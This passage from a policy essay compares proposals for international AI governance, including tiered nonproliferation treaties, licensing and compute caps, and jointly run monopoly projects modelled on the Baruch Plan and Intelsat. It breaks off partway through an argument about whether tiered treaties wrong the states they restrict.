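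Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect three difficulties. Excluded states would resent doing without a technology that has civilian uses, and companies inside the club would want to sell it to them. This pressure would increase as the danger seemed to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on weapons and related technology, replaced the strict Western committee on exports to communist countries. The major powers might also make exceptions for their friends, or stop providing the rewards and threats that keep other states compliant. Finally, apart from the chips, AI may be harder to monitor than nuclear technology.

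Compensation would work only if states could get the benefits of AI without the dangerous technology. If ordinary economies depended on the same chips as advanced AI, the authors think restricting those chips would be difficult or impossible. A leaky regime could even be worse than none, because a state with little computing power might neglect safety to catch up.

NPT+ would also fail if the members of the club kept taking greater risks. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, another warhead was worth relatively little, so they could agree to reduce their arsenals. AI might develop similarly if researchers learned to make one class of systems safe, and if more dangerous systems offered only modest gains. But if each advance still gave members a good reason to risk the next, having fewer competitors would only delay a disaster. Emery-Xu and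 colleagues do not know which is more likely, and conclude that it is too soon to choose between NPT+, verified limits on all states and an international monopoly.

### Rogue actors and ordinary states

Some nonproliferation plans would leave ordinary states free to build what they liked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines nonproliferation with deterrence and economic competition. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

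Their nonproliferation plan has three parts. Governments would track high-end chips through shipments, inventories and location features in the chips, and would stop smuggling. Developers would protect the weights of their most advanced models from theft. They would also build in safeguards against malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", whom they define as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Their plan therefore restricts some states as well as terrorists, but it does not require France or Brazil to stop developing AI. The authors even recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and manufacture advanced chips at home. The threat of sabotage by its rivals, a form of deterrence discussed later, would restrain a state that tried to dominate the rest.

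This is not a tiered treaty, because the pariah states would have agreed to nothing and received nothing, while all other states would keep their right to develop AI. It would still give chip exporters considerable power over importers. There is no agreed list of pariah states, so the governments that controlled the chip supply would decide which states counted as pariahs. Even a state in good standing would have to accept some tracking of its chips.

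Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, explicitly modelled his proposal for AI on the NPT. In a New York Times op-ed, summarised in Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, he argued that American chip controls had failed because Chinese companies had rented data centres abroad, combined older chips and copied American advances, leaving their models only months behind. He proposed that Washington drop the controls in exchange for a joint strategy with China to keep advanced AI from rogue actors. The Wire China, introducing an interview with him, compared such an agreement to US-Soviet nuclear weapons agreements.

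Mallaby repeated the call in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, he wrote that the world needed "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty" and that Washington must negotiate joint safety principles "with China and other powers".

His treaty would make China one of the guardians, whereas American export controls treat it as a state to keep from the frontier. Any agreement may require this change in China's status. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that keeps it permanently in second place. If so, China would not agree to an upper tier in which it was a junior member.

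The obligations of states such as Brazil under this bargain are less clear. A treaty between the United States and China cannot create duties for a third state, so the two could deny Brazil chips and models but could not legally oblige it to forgo frontier AI. To reproduce the NPT, they would have to persuade Brazil to join a treaty renouncing frontier AI. Otherwise, the bargain is closer to the American–Soviet understanding that led to the NPT than to the NPT itself.

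China would also have to change its policy on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Under a rule like the NPT's Article I, publication would count as a transfer to every state and terrorist group. Mallaby (2026) wants a crackdown on such models because users can remove their safeguards, but he also reported that Xi Jinping had recommitted China to them in a July speech.

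| Proposal | States that keep frontier AI | What others give up | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | A club of a few major powers | Development of the restricted technology | Economic compensation, perhaps with access through APIs |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | All except small pariah states | Nothing by agreement; exporters deny chips and weights to rogue actors | Nothing for the states denied |
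| Mallaby's AI equivalent of the NPT | The United States and China, perhaps with other powers | No defined duty for third states; the powers keep advanced AI from rogue actors | No defined compensation for third states |

The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, objects that the NPT did not stop four more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. But three of them never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. These cases are therefore better evidence about states outside the treaty than about those that stayed in it. That distinction may not help the case for an AI treaty much, since a single state outside it could build an uncontrollable system.

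The same article argues that American allies gave up the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them. Emery-Xu and colleagues largely agree, crediting the major powers' guarantees and threats with making the NPT work. The two sources disagree more over whether anyone could offer such a guarantee for AI. Cyberattacks are already common, and the Free Beacon doubts that any leader would give up advanced defensive tools in the hope that another country would punish an attacker. A promise to retaliate after a nuclear strike is easier to believe because the strike would be rare and unmistakable.

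Foreign Affairs' *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of an essay on the nuclear analogy, makes a more general criticism. Nuclear material is much easier to track and count than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while most AI comes from private companies that move faster than regulators. Emery-Xu and colleagues see some advantage in private ownership, because companies cannot break the law as freely as states break treaties. Even countries that lag in technology have imposed billion-dollar fines on Google. But they also expect governments to take more control as AI becomes more powerful, which could remove this advantage.

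### Tiers without a treaty

Frontier states can restrict others without waiting for such an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that nonproliferation can work through a treaty, informal cooperation such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, or unilateral action. American controls on chip exports are largely unilateral. Chip companies around the world depend on American design software, so the United States can impose conditions on sales between foreign firms.

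These controls give the excluded states no compensation and no vote. They also depend entirely on enforcement, because the excluded states have not promised to comply. When a Chinese company rents chips in a third country, it may be evading an American policy, but China is not breaking a promise.

In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted access to a finished model, Fable, from the American company Anthropic. According to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the order at first applied only to non-Americans. Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. Francis (2026) writes that the public regained access about a week before the Chinese company Moonshot released a rival, Kimi K3.

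The order concerned the use of a model and did not take away any state's right to train its own. But it matters for a tiered treaty because the lower tier would receive access to models like Fable in place of that right. The Economist concluded that the government had made clear it put Americans' access before foreigners'. A company can cut off an API within minutes, whereas a nuclear reactor keeps running at least until its fuel runs out, even if the supplier's government changes its mind. A state that had given up its own frontier AI would therefore want the treaty to guarantee access, for instance by forbidding any suspension unless inspectors had found a breach.

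Open-weight models offer more secure access, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has already downloaded. The Economist reports that China's best models are only months behind America's and mostly open-weight, and that one of them, GLM 5.2, matches the best of the previous American generation. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warns that a British ban on such models would most hurt firms that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. A nonproliferation treaty that stopped their release would deprive Britain of a source of models it already has, and the compensation would need to cover this loss too.

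According to Chatham House, Washington and Beijing both currently focus on who may have AI models rather than on what the models do. A tiered treaty would write this approach into law. A ban on superintelligence starts from what the models do, but a single treaty could include both tiers and a ban.

### A ban at the top and tiers below it

Suppose a treaty bans superintelligence for every party but lets the United States and China keep training models just below that threshold, while all other parties must stay far below it. For example, the treaty might limit training to 10²⁶ operations for the United States and China and 10²⁴ for everyone else.

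Such a treaty is best described as a tiered treaty that contains an equal ban on superintelligence for every state. If the United States and Brazil swapped places in it, the ban would stay the same for both, but their rights to train frontier AI would be reversed. The treaty would resemble a chemical weapons convention under which two countries could make every ingredient of a nerve agent as long as they stopped before the final reaction.

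The narrow gap below the upper line would also make the ban fragile. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate cited in MIRI's draft, and the limits stayed fixed, the time before a permitted run could match what a run at the upper line would have achieved at signing would be

t = ln(S/L) / ln 3 years

where S is the upper line and L is the limit for the state concerned. For a privileged state that may use 90 per cent of S, the answer is about five weeks. For a state limited to 1 per cent of S, it is about four years and two months. The parties would have to lower both limits regularly to preserve even the ban that they all shared.

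Inspectors would have little time to react to deliberate cheating. A data centre that took 90 days to reach 90 per cent of the upper line could cross it by running for another ten days. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that verification must expose a violation early enough for other states to stop it, and ten days may not be enough.

NPT+ avoids much of this difficulty because it puts no verified ceiling on the club. The mixed treaty would need one, so the major powers would have to accept the kind of limit that Emery-Xu and colleagues could not find in the historical record, while everyone else would still have to accept a lower one. A wider gap would make the ceiling easier to enforce. If the two states had to stop at a tenth of the upper line, the same data centre would need another 90 days to cross it instead of ten, and improved methods would take about two years to close the gap. But the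 two states would then give up much of the frontier AI that the tiers were supposed to let them keep.

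## Tiers of companies: licences instead of privileged states

A treaty could limit who develops advanced AI without giving any state special status. Companies would need a licence to train models above a FLOP threshold, and any company in any country could apply on the same terms. The upper tier would consist of licensed companies. All states would have the same obligations, which they do not have under the NPT.

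*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which national regulators issue the licences. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states rather than companies, by checking whether each state regulated its AI industry well enough.

The idea comes partly from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves enforcement to states. If a country does not meet the standards, the US aviation regulator can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States, and China and the European Union have related policies. Any country whose airlines want to fly to these markets therefore has a strong reason to meet the standards.

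### From standards to trade limits

A few major players could found the IAIO and admit others later, according to a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. The founders would first agree on minimum standards. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each state would have to require three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need one for any model trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10²⁴. It would tell the regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
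- A company that trained models with more than a certain amount of computing power would need one for itself. It would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had complied with earlier rules.
- A data centre with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would also need one. Its operator would account for its chips, report customers who trained frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed companies.

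MIRI's draft forbids training above 10²⁴ operations, whereas this scheme would allow it under supervision. The limit for data centres is low. The world's AI chips had the combined power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A centre with 1,000 H100s would therefore have one twenty-thousandth of the total. Running at half their theoretical speed, those 1,000 chips could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days.

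The IAIO would then assess each state's laws and its ability to enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already assesses countries in a similar way. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though they concede its effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

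Certified states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and they could refuse to sell those states advanced chips and models. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this rule. In the basic version, each state decides whether to impose the restrictions. In the strong version, a state must write them into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. Governments usually prefer to leave punishing a violator to others, but under the strong version punishment would be automatic unless governments acted to stop it. However, Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow until at most the basic version remained.

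Import limits would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An airliner has a country of registration, but a customs officer cannot see which AI model helped to design a machine part. China would pose the largest problem if it stayed uncertified. Its open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. A Brazilian company that built its product on one of these models could lose its customers in certified states.

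Harack sees it as an advantage that the scheme needs no treaty, since each state could act through its own trade law. A government that dislikes international institutions might find it easier to take part, but it could also change its mind without breaking a promise. A treaty could contain the same rules and make them harder to abandon.

The scheme also excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and more difficult. National laws often make similar exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act as the clearest example. A government could therefore continue a project without a licence by moving it into its defence ministry. Every state can use the exemption, but it most benefits those that can already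 build frontier AI.

### A cap above the licences

Licensing can also be combined with a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty with two FLOP thresholds that apply to every party. Above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ operations, states must prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ operations and the Moratorium Threshold, developers must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever the number of operations.

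The regulated band starts low, at 10²¹ operations, which a model with one billion parameters reaches after training on about 170 billion tokens. MIRI's draft would let a developer use ten times as many operations without permission. Miotti's draft is also stricter about existing models, because its ban on possession and use would cover any model above the cap, including those that companies already sell.

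Within the band, each state would write its own rules. The treaty would only oblige the parties to negotiate over an agency that could verify compliance and adjust the thresholds, so one country might require thorough audits while another required only a form. A certification scheme like the one Trager and colleagues propose could prevent this. Inspection is also unfinished, because states would report their large concentrations of chips but would only undertake to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators to work inside their borders. The treaty would enter into force once any two states ratified it, so it could start without either frontier state.

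*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a cap on computation and common standards under one international agency. The agency and its member states would agree on the limits, which would become law in each state. Members could also set standards for systems below the limit but above a lower threshold. States outside the agreement would lose access to high-end chips. The rules would be the same for all members, but the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate them first.

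The Future of Life Institute has since called for licensing without waiting for such an agency. In a statement of 24 September 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), urged every country to introduce a licensing regime immediately. He wants companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before developing it and again before releasing it. He also calls for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and for countries to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. He wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

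Aguirre's statement addresses all countries, but some could enforce these demands better than others. Kenya could refuse to let an American model into its market, but only the country where a company trains its models can easily stop the training before it starts. The required guarantee could also work as a ban, because no regulator could license a superintelligent system if no company could show in advance that it would stay under control.

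### The same rule for unequal industries

Licensing can sort states into tiers even though it treats every applicant alike. According to this argument, almost all licences for the most capable models would go to American and Chinese companies, because developing frontier AI takes enormous computing power and those two countries have most of it. Their governments would gain as well, because a state can tax and regulate the companies on its territory and influence who gets their models. The United States and China would then have much the same advantages as in a tiered treaty, although the text would name neither country.

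The figures on computing power support this argument, especially for the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates national shares from customs records and domestic production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models.

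Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese figures are uncertain because of smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025. But its middle estimate, 660,000, was only about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

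China is a much stronger competitor in AI models than these shares suggest. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China together account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

The argument is weaker for less advanced models. A company can rent chips instead of buying them, and at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.7 million. Companies in many countries could afford that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million. Under licensing, many states could therefore have companies in the upper tier, but few of those companies could reach the frontier.

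The last step of the argument, from companies to their governments, is also sound. The restrictions on Fable showed that the US government could decide whether foreigners were allowed to use an American company's model. A licensing treaty would leave this power in place unless its terms removed it. Licensing therefore affects states very unequally, even though it places the same obligations on all of them.

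### Open entry, revocation and foreign inspectors

Supporters of licensing can reply that it has no cut-off date, unlike the NPT. A company founded in Lagos ten years from now could still get a licence. The distribution of computing power may also change. In 2025 Epoch AI listed plans for large data centres in countries including India, France and the United Arab Emirates, but so far the American share has been rising.

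Open entry also depends on access to chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying them, because exporting governments also weigh other factors. The United States could therefore accept that Kenya regulated AI well and still refuse to sell it chips. A treaty could prevent this by requiring members to supply certified states on equal terms, but the United States would then lose some of its freedom to treat countries differently.

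Licences can also be revoked, whereas nuclear-weapon status under the NPT is permanent. But under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a company's own government would revoke its licence, and the IAIO could withdraw certification only from the whole state. If it decertified the United States, other members would have to cut off AI trade with the country that has most of the world's computing power, and they might prefer to tolerate the violation. Revocation would be a credible threat to a company that defied its government, but a much weaker one to a frontier state that protected its companies.

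Foreign inspections could make the system fairer by letting states without frontier AI check those that have it. The Indian Express article recommends that India strengthen its AI Safety Institute so that Indian evaluators help shape how regulators test models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes international checks ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres.

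Trager and colleagues would leave inspections of the most advanced laboratories to domestic regulators, because international inspectors could learn valuable technical secrets and pass them on. The IAIO would inspect companies directly only at a state's request, as a service for countries that could not afford their own regulator. In practice, international staff would examine companies in poorer countries while Americans examined American ones, an imbalance similar to that in the NPT's inspections.

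A partial solution would be to let foreign evaluators test a model without seeing how the developer made it. Trager and colleagues think some tests, such as checking whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack, need little knowledge of a company's methods. Such tests would not reveal a secret training run, so inspectors would still need to check data centres.

### A start-up in Kenya and a laboratory in the United States

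Suppose a start-up in Nairobi and an established laboratory in San Francisco both want to train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, each needs a licence for the company and another for the model, and each must use a licensed data centre.

The laboratory applies to an American regulator. It can document years of compliance, and it has its own chips. With 100,000 H100s at half speed, it could finish the run in about a day and a half.

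If the IAIO has not certified Kenya, the start-up may be unable to buy chips or sell its product in certified states, however careful it is. Kenya could save the cost of building a technical agency by asking the IAIO to monitor the company, but would still have to enforce the rules itself. The start-up also has no record of compliance, so a fair rule would need some way for new companies to qualify, such as a provisional licence with closer supervision.

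Even with a licence, the start-up needs computing power. The run would take about 140 days on 1,000 rented H100s. If the chips were American and Washington refused permission, the start-up could not use its licence. Its application would have met the same standard as the laboratory's, but the start-up would also have depended on two governments and an international organisation.

Under Miotti's treaty, both applications would fail because the model is six times over the cap. Both companies could still train models with up to 10²⁴ operations, which the start-up could do in about 23 days on its rented chips. The laboratory could run more experiments and serve more customers, but it could not legally train a larger model. The cap would therefore narrow the gap between them more than an open licensing system would, mainly by preventing the laboratory from training models that the start-up could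 never have afforded to build.

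## One international project with a monopoly

Miotti's cap has no exceptions. An internationalized monopoly keeps such a cap for every state and company but allows one jointly governed project to exceed it.

A monopoly therefore differs from an equal ban only above the limit. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, a ban would stop everyone from training a model with 10²⁵. Under a monopoly, the joint project could train that model if its members agreed. The members could forbid the project from building superintelligence or make that its goal.

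The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", citing as precedents CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. The partnership would not have a monopoly. It would compete with American and Chinese companies, as Airbus competes with Boeing, and would not oblige anyone else to stop developing advanced AI.

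### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a monopoly of this kind for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The proposal grew out of a study for the State Department known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In that study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors and unanimously concluded that it could not provide security.

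Their main reason was that peaceful and military programmes need much the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers policing others, and an agency that did no research of its own would not recognise new ways of making a bomb. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating would also have a motive to cheat.

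Barnard and colleagues proposed to take the dangerous work away from states altogether. An Atomic Development Authority would:

- own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, and do all the mining and refining
- run every plant that enriched uranium or produced plutonium
- carry out all research on atomic explosives.

States and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. Under licence, they could also run power reactors on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

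This division would simplify inspection. A uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. Under an AI monopoly, a large training run outside the joint project would be illegal in the same way. However, inspectors would find it harder to recognise than a mine, because a data centre that trains models can also run existing ones, and running them would remain legal.

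Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His version added swift punishment for violators, which no state could veto. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such punishment. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for long debate.

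The plan would take effect in stages, with the Authority taking control first of raw materials, then of production plants and finally of research on explosives. The United States would release its knowledge in step, revealing how to build a bomb only in the last stage. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days by proposing an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram. Each government wanted the other to take the greater risk first. Gromyko's ban applied equally to every state, but only the United States had weapons to destroy. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to the Authority's geologists and give up control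 of its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs.

The veto was just as divisive. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could not block decisions it opposed. Andrei Vyshinsky, speaking for the Soviet Union in later debates, described the proposed agency as a trust that the United States would dominate through its majority. He denied that his government wanted a ban without inspection, but he wanted control over all stages of production to begin at the same time.

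Better terms might not have saved the plan. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

### MAGIC

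The closest equivalent for AI is the Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all economically useful work. The consortium would be a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and everyone else would be limited to runs of 10²⁴ operations. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs and deny advanced chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) combines the consortium with a global cap on computing power, so that its researchers would not be in a race.

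MAGIC would work in stages rather than try to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as the largest in 2023 and look for designs that they could understand and keep within set bounds. They would move to more capable models only after proving these safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for new discoveries. The first products would be narrow systems for scientific problems such as curing cancer, and general-purpose systems would come later.

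The consortium would share these benefits among its members. A scientific discovery costs almost nothing to pass on, so Kenya could receive the same cure as the United States. But some discoveries would be too dangerous to share. A method that let a small model perform as well as a large one could also make the largest models much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before releasing it, even to researchers from member states.

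Security would also limit who could take part. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet. They would undergo background checks, have their private lives monitored and could face prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many states could join the ban while only some took part in the most advanced research. All members would then have the same duties but different access to the project's knowledge.

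The proposal does not address political feasibility, and it has no voting rule. The consortium's fairness would depend largely on the rule chosen, because the members would have to decide what counted as proof of safety, when to train a larger model and how to divide the profits.

### The Intelsat model

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, offers one way to divide votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had a large technological lead and could have built the system alone, but it chose to work with allies, partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. The first agreements took two years to negotiate, and the satellites covered the globe by 1969, five years after the founding members signed.

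Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system, based on its telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes at first. The count also included long-distance calls within a country, which increased the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Together, new members could hold no more than 17 per cent, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

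However, important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. After 60 days without agreement, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 per cent for certain decisions, including those on budgets and launches, so the Europeans could only delay them.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the American share to 40 per cent. The United States had accepted from the beginning that it would have to renegotiate and would probably lose influence.

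Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a tentative plan on this history. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries and large companies could buy shares later. Members would need permission to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop AGI, and would eventually build superintelligence.

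Votes would follow ownership. The United States would have 52 per cent, and the other founders would together have 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that complied with the limit, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent.

The United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would together have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to take these decisions without any other country. The 10 per cent set aside for compliant countries would average about 0.05 per cent each, but a seat on the board would require more than 1 per cent of the investment.

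Companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise from 52 to about 68 per cent. The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the rule on the founders' consent would restrain it.

China could buy shares, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group, assuming that the United States would refuse to include it. China could object to this for the same reason Vyshinsky objected to Baruch's plan. If China stayed out and kept developing frontier AI, the project would be a joint laboratory competing with a very strong rival.

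A renegotiation like the one that made Intelsat more equal might also come too late in an AI project. Forethought's proposed founding treaty would be replaced by a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. American influence in Intelsat declined as other countries caught up. But by the time an AI project's members renegotiated, one of them would probably already control most of the votes over an extremely powerful technology, and it might see little reason to give them up.

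### Three ways to count votes

The choice of voting rule can reverse a decision even when every member has the same duties. Suppose a hypothetical project has five members.

| Member | Contribution | Population | Equal votes | Votes by contribution | Votes by population | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a frontier state | $52 billion | 300 million | 20% | 52% | 10% | 27.3% |
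| B, a frontier state | $25 billion | 1,200 million | 20% | 25% | 40% | 28.3% |
| C, rich, no frontier AI | $15 billion | 150 million | 20% | 15% | 5% | 13.3% |
| D, large and poor | $6 billion | 1,200 million | 20% | 6% | 40% | 22.0% |
| E, small and poor | $2 billion | 150 million | 20% | 2% | 5% | 9.0% |

Two members, A and C, want the project to train a system more powerful than any that exists, and the other three are opposed. The treaty requires a two-thirds majority. If votes are weighted by contribution, A and C have 67 per cent and win. They have 40 per cent if each member has an equal vote and 15 per cent if votes are weighted by population, and lose in both cases.

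Blocking a decision takes more than a third of the votes, so the voting rules also change who can do it. If votes depend on contributions, A can block a decision alone. If they depend on population, B and D can each do so. If every member has an equal vote, any two can, so D and E could stop a project even though they contribute only 8 per cent of the money. A might then refuse to pay for it.

The last column gives equal weight to all three measures. For each member, the share of votes is

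w = (1/n + c/C + p/P) / 3

where n is the number of members, c and p are the member's contribution and population, and C and P are the totals for all members. No member can now block a decision alone. The two frontier states together have 55.7 per cent, which is enough for ordinary decisions, but they need C or D for major ones. A treaty could get a similar result by counting votes twice and requiring a majority both of members and of contributions.

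Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to recruit from many countries and to spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Guards could not stop a powerful state from seizing a plant on its own territory, but the state would gain little if its rivals had similar plants on theirs.

MAGIC would put its work in one neutral place, such as Singapore, or in fewer than ten linked laboratories. A single site is easier to protect from spies, but whoever seized it would have all of the project's work. Forethought would put half of the computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members could shut down the data centres, and each member would hold part of the encrypted model. Nobody could decrypt the model without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. This would be a stronger check on the United States than its partners' 15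 per cent of the votes, if engineers could make it work.

### Ending the race, concentrating power

The main argument for a monopoly is that it could remove the pressure to skimp on safety. Today, a company that pauses to test a dangerous model may lose its lead. A project without competitors could pause for months, and Forethought thinks even that could be very valuable. The project could also share the benefits of AI with states that could never have built the technology themselves.

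These advantages depend on keeping competitors out. Forethought's plan would probably make AGI arrive sooner, because it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is to build a lead that later allows the project to proceed more cautiously. If China or another rival stayed close behind, there would be less time to prepare and no safe lead to allow that caution.

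The most serious objection is that a monopoly would concentrate power. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) list several possible outcomes after someone builds AGI, including one in which not much changes, partly because competitors soon catch up. A successful monopoly would prevent competitors from catching up, so whoever controlled the project would control the most powerful technology in the world without a rival to restrain them.

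How much this counts against the design depends on the alternative. Scher and colleagues warn that on the current path, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. A joint project would give more people a say. Forethought also thinks such a project would reduce the risk of dictatorship compared with a project run by the United States alone, but might increase the risk of abuse compared with well-regulated private companies.

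The checks on the United States could be weak. Forethought's plan would require a two-thirds vote to act against a violator, so the United States could use its 52 per cent to block any action against itself. Baruch had wanted to abolish this kind of veto, although doing so carried little risk for his country, which expected to be in the majority. A treaty could stop a member accused of a violation from voting on its own case.

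Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would have one or more companies develop AGI, with shareholders from many countries and under rules set by a government, instead of a single international project. He argues that this is more inclusive and practical than the Intelsat model, especially if AGI is near, because it is close to how companies already work. It would spread the profits more widely, at least among people and states that could afford shares. But it would not end the race between companies unless governments added limits.

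A monopoly could also build the system that the ban on everyone else was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including international standards bodies, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs that MAGIC would pursue. They would make the project wait until it had proof, but its scientists and paying members would have a strong interest in deciding that they had waited long enough.

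MIRI's draft would put the ban first and includes a "globally-monitored AI development project" only among the possible conditions for lifting it. World leaders might also require solutions to other problems, including the concentration of power, before lifting the ban. The draft doesn't say that all states would own or run the project. An American or Chinese laboratory with foreign inspectors could meet its description, so the parties would still have to settle ownership and voting rights before they lifted the ban.

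## Whether a tiered treaty wrongs the states it restricts

The members of a joint project would at least share what they denied to everyone else. Under a tiered treaty a few states keep it for themselves, and critics of the NPT have argued since the 1960s that this wrongs the others. Their argument from discrimination has three premises:

1. A treaty that gives some states a lasting privilege needs a reason for treating the rest differently.
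2. All that sets the privileged states apart is that they had the weapon first.
3. Having been first is not a good enough reason.

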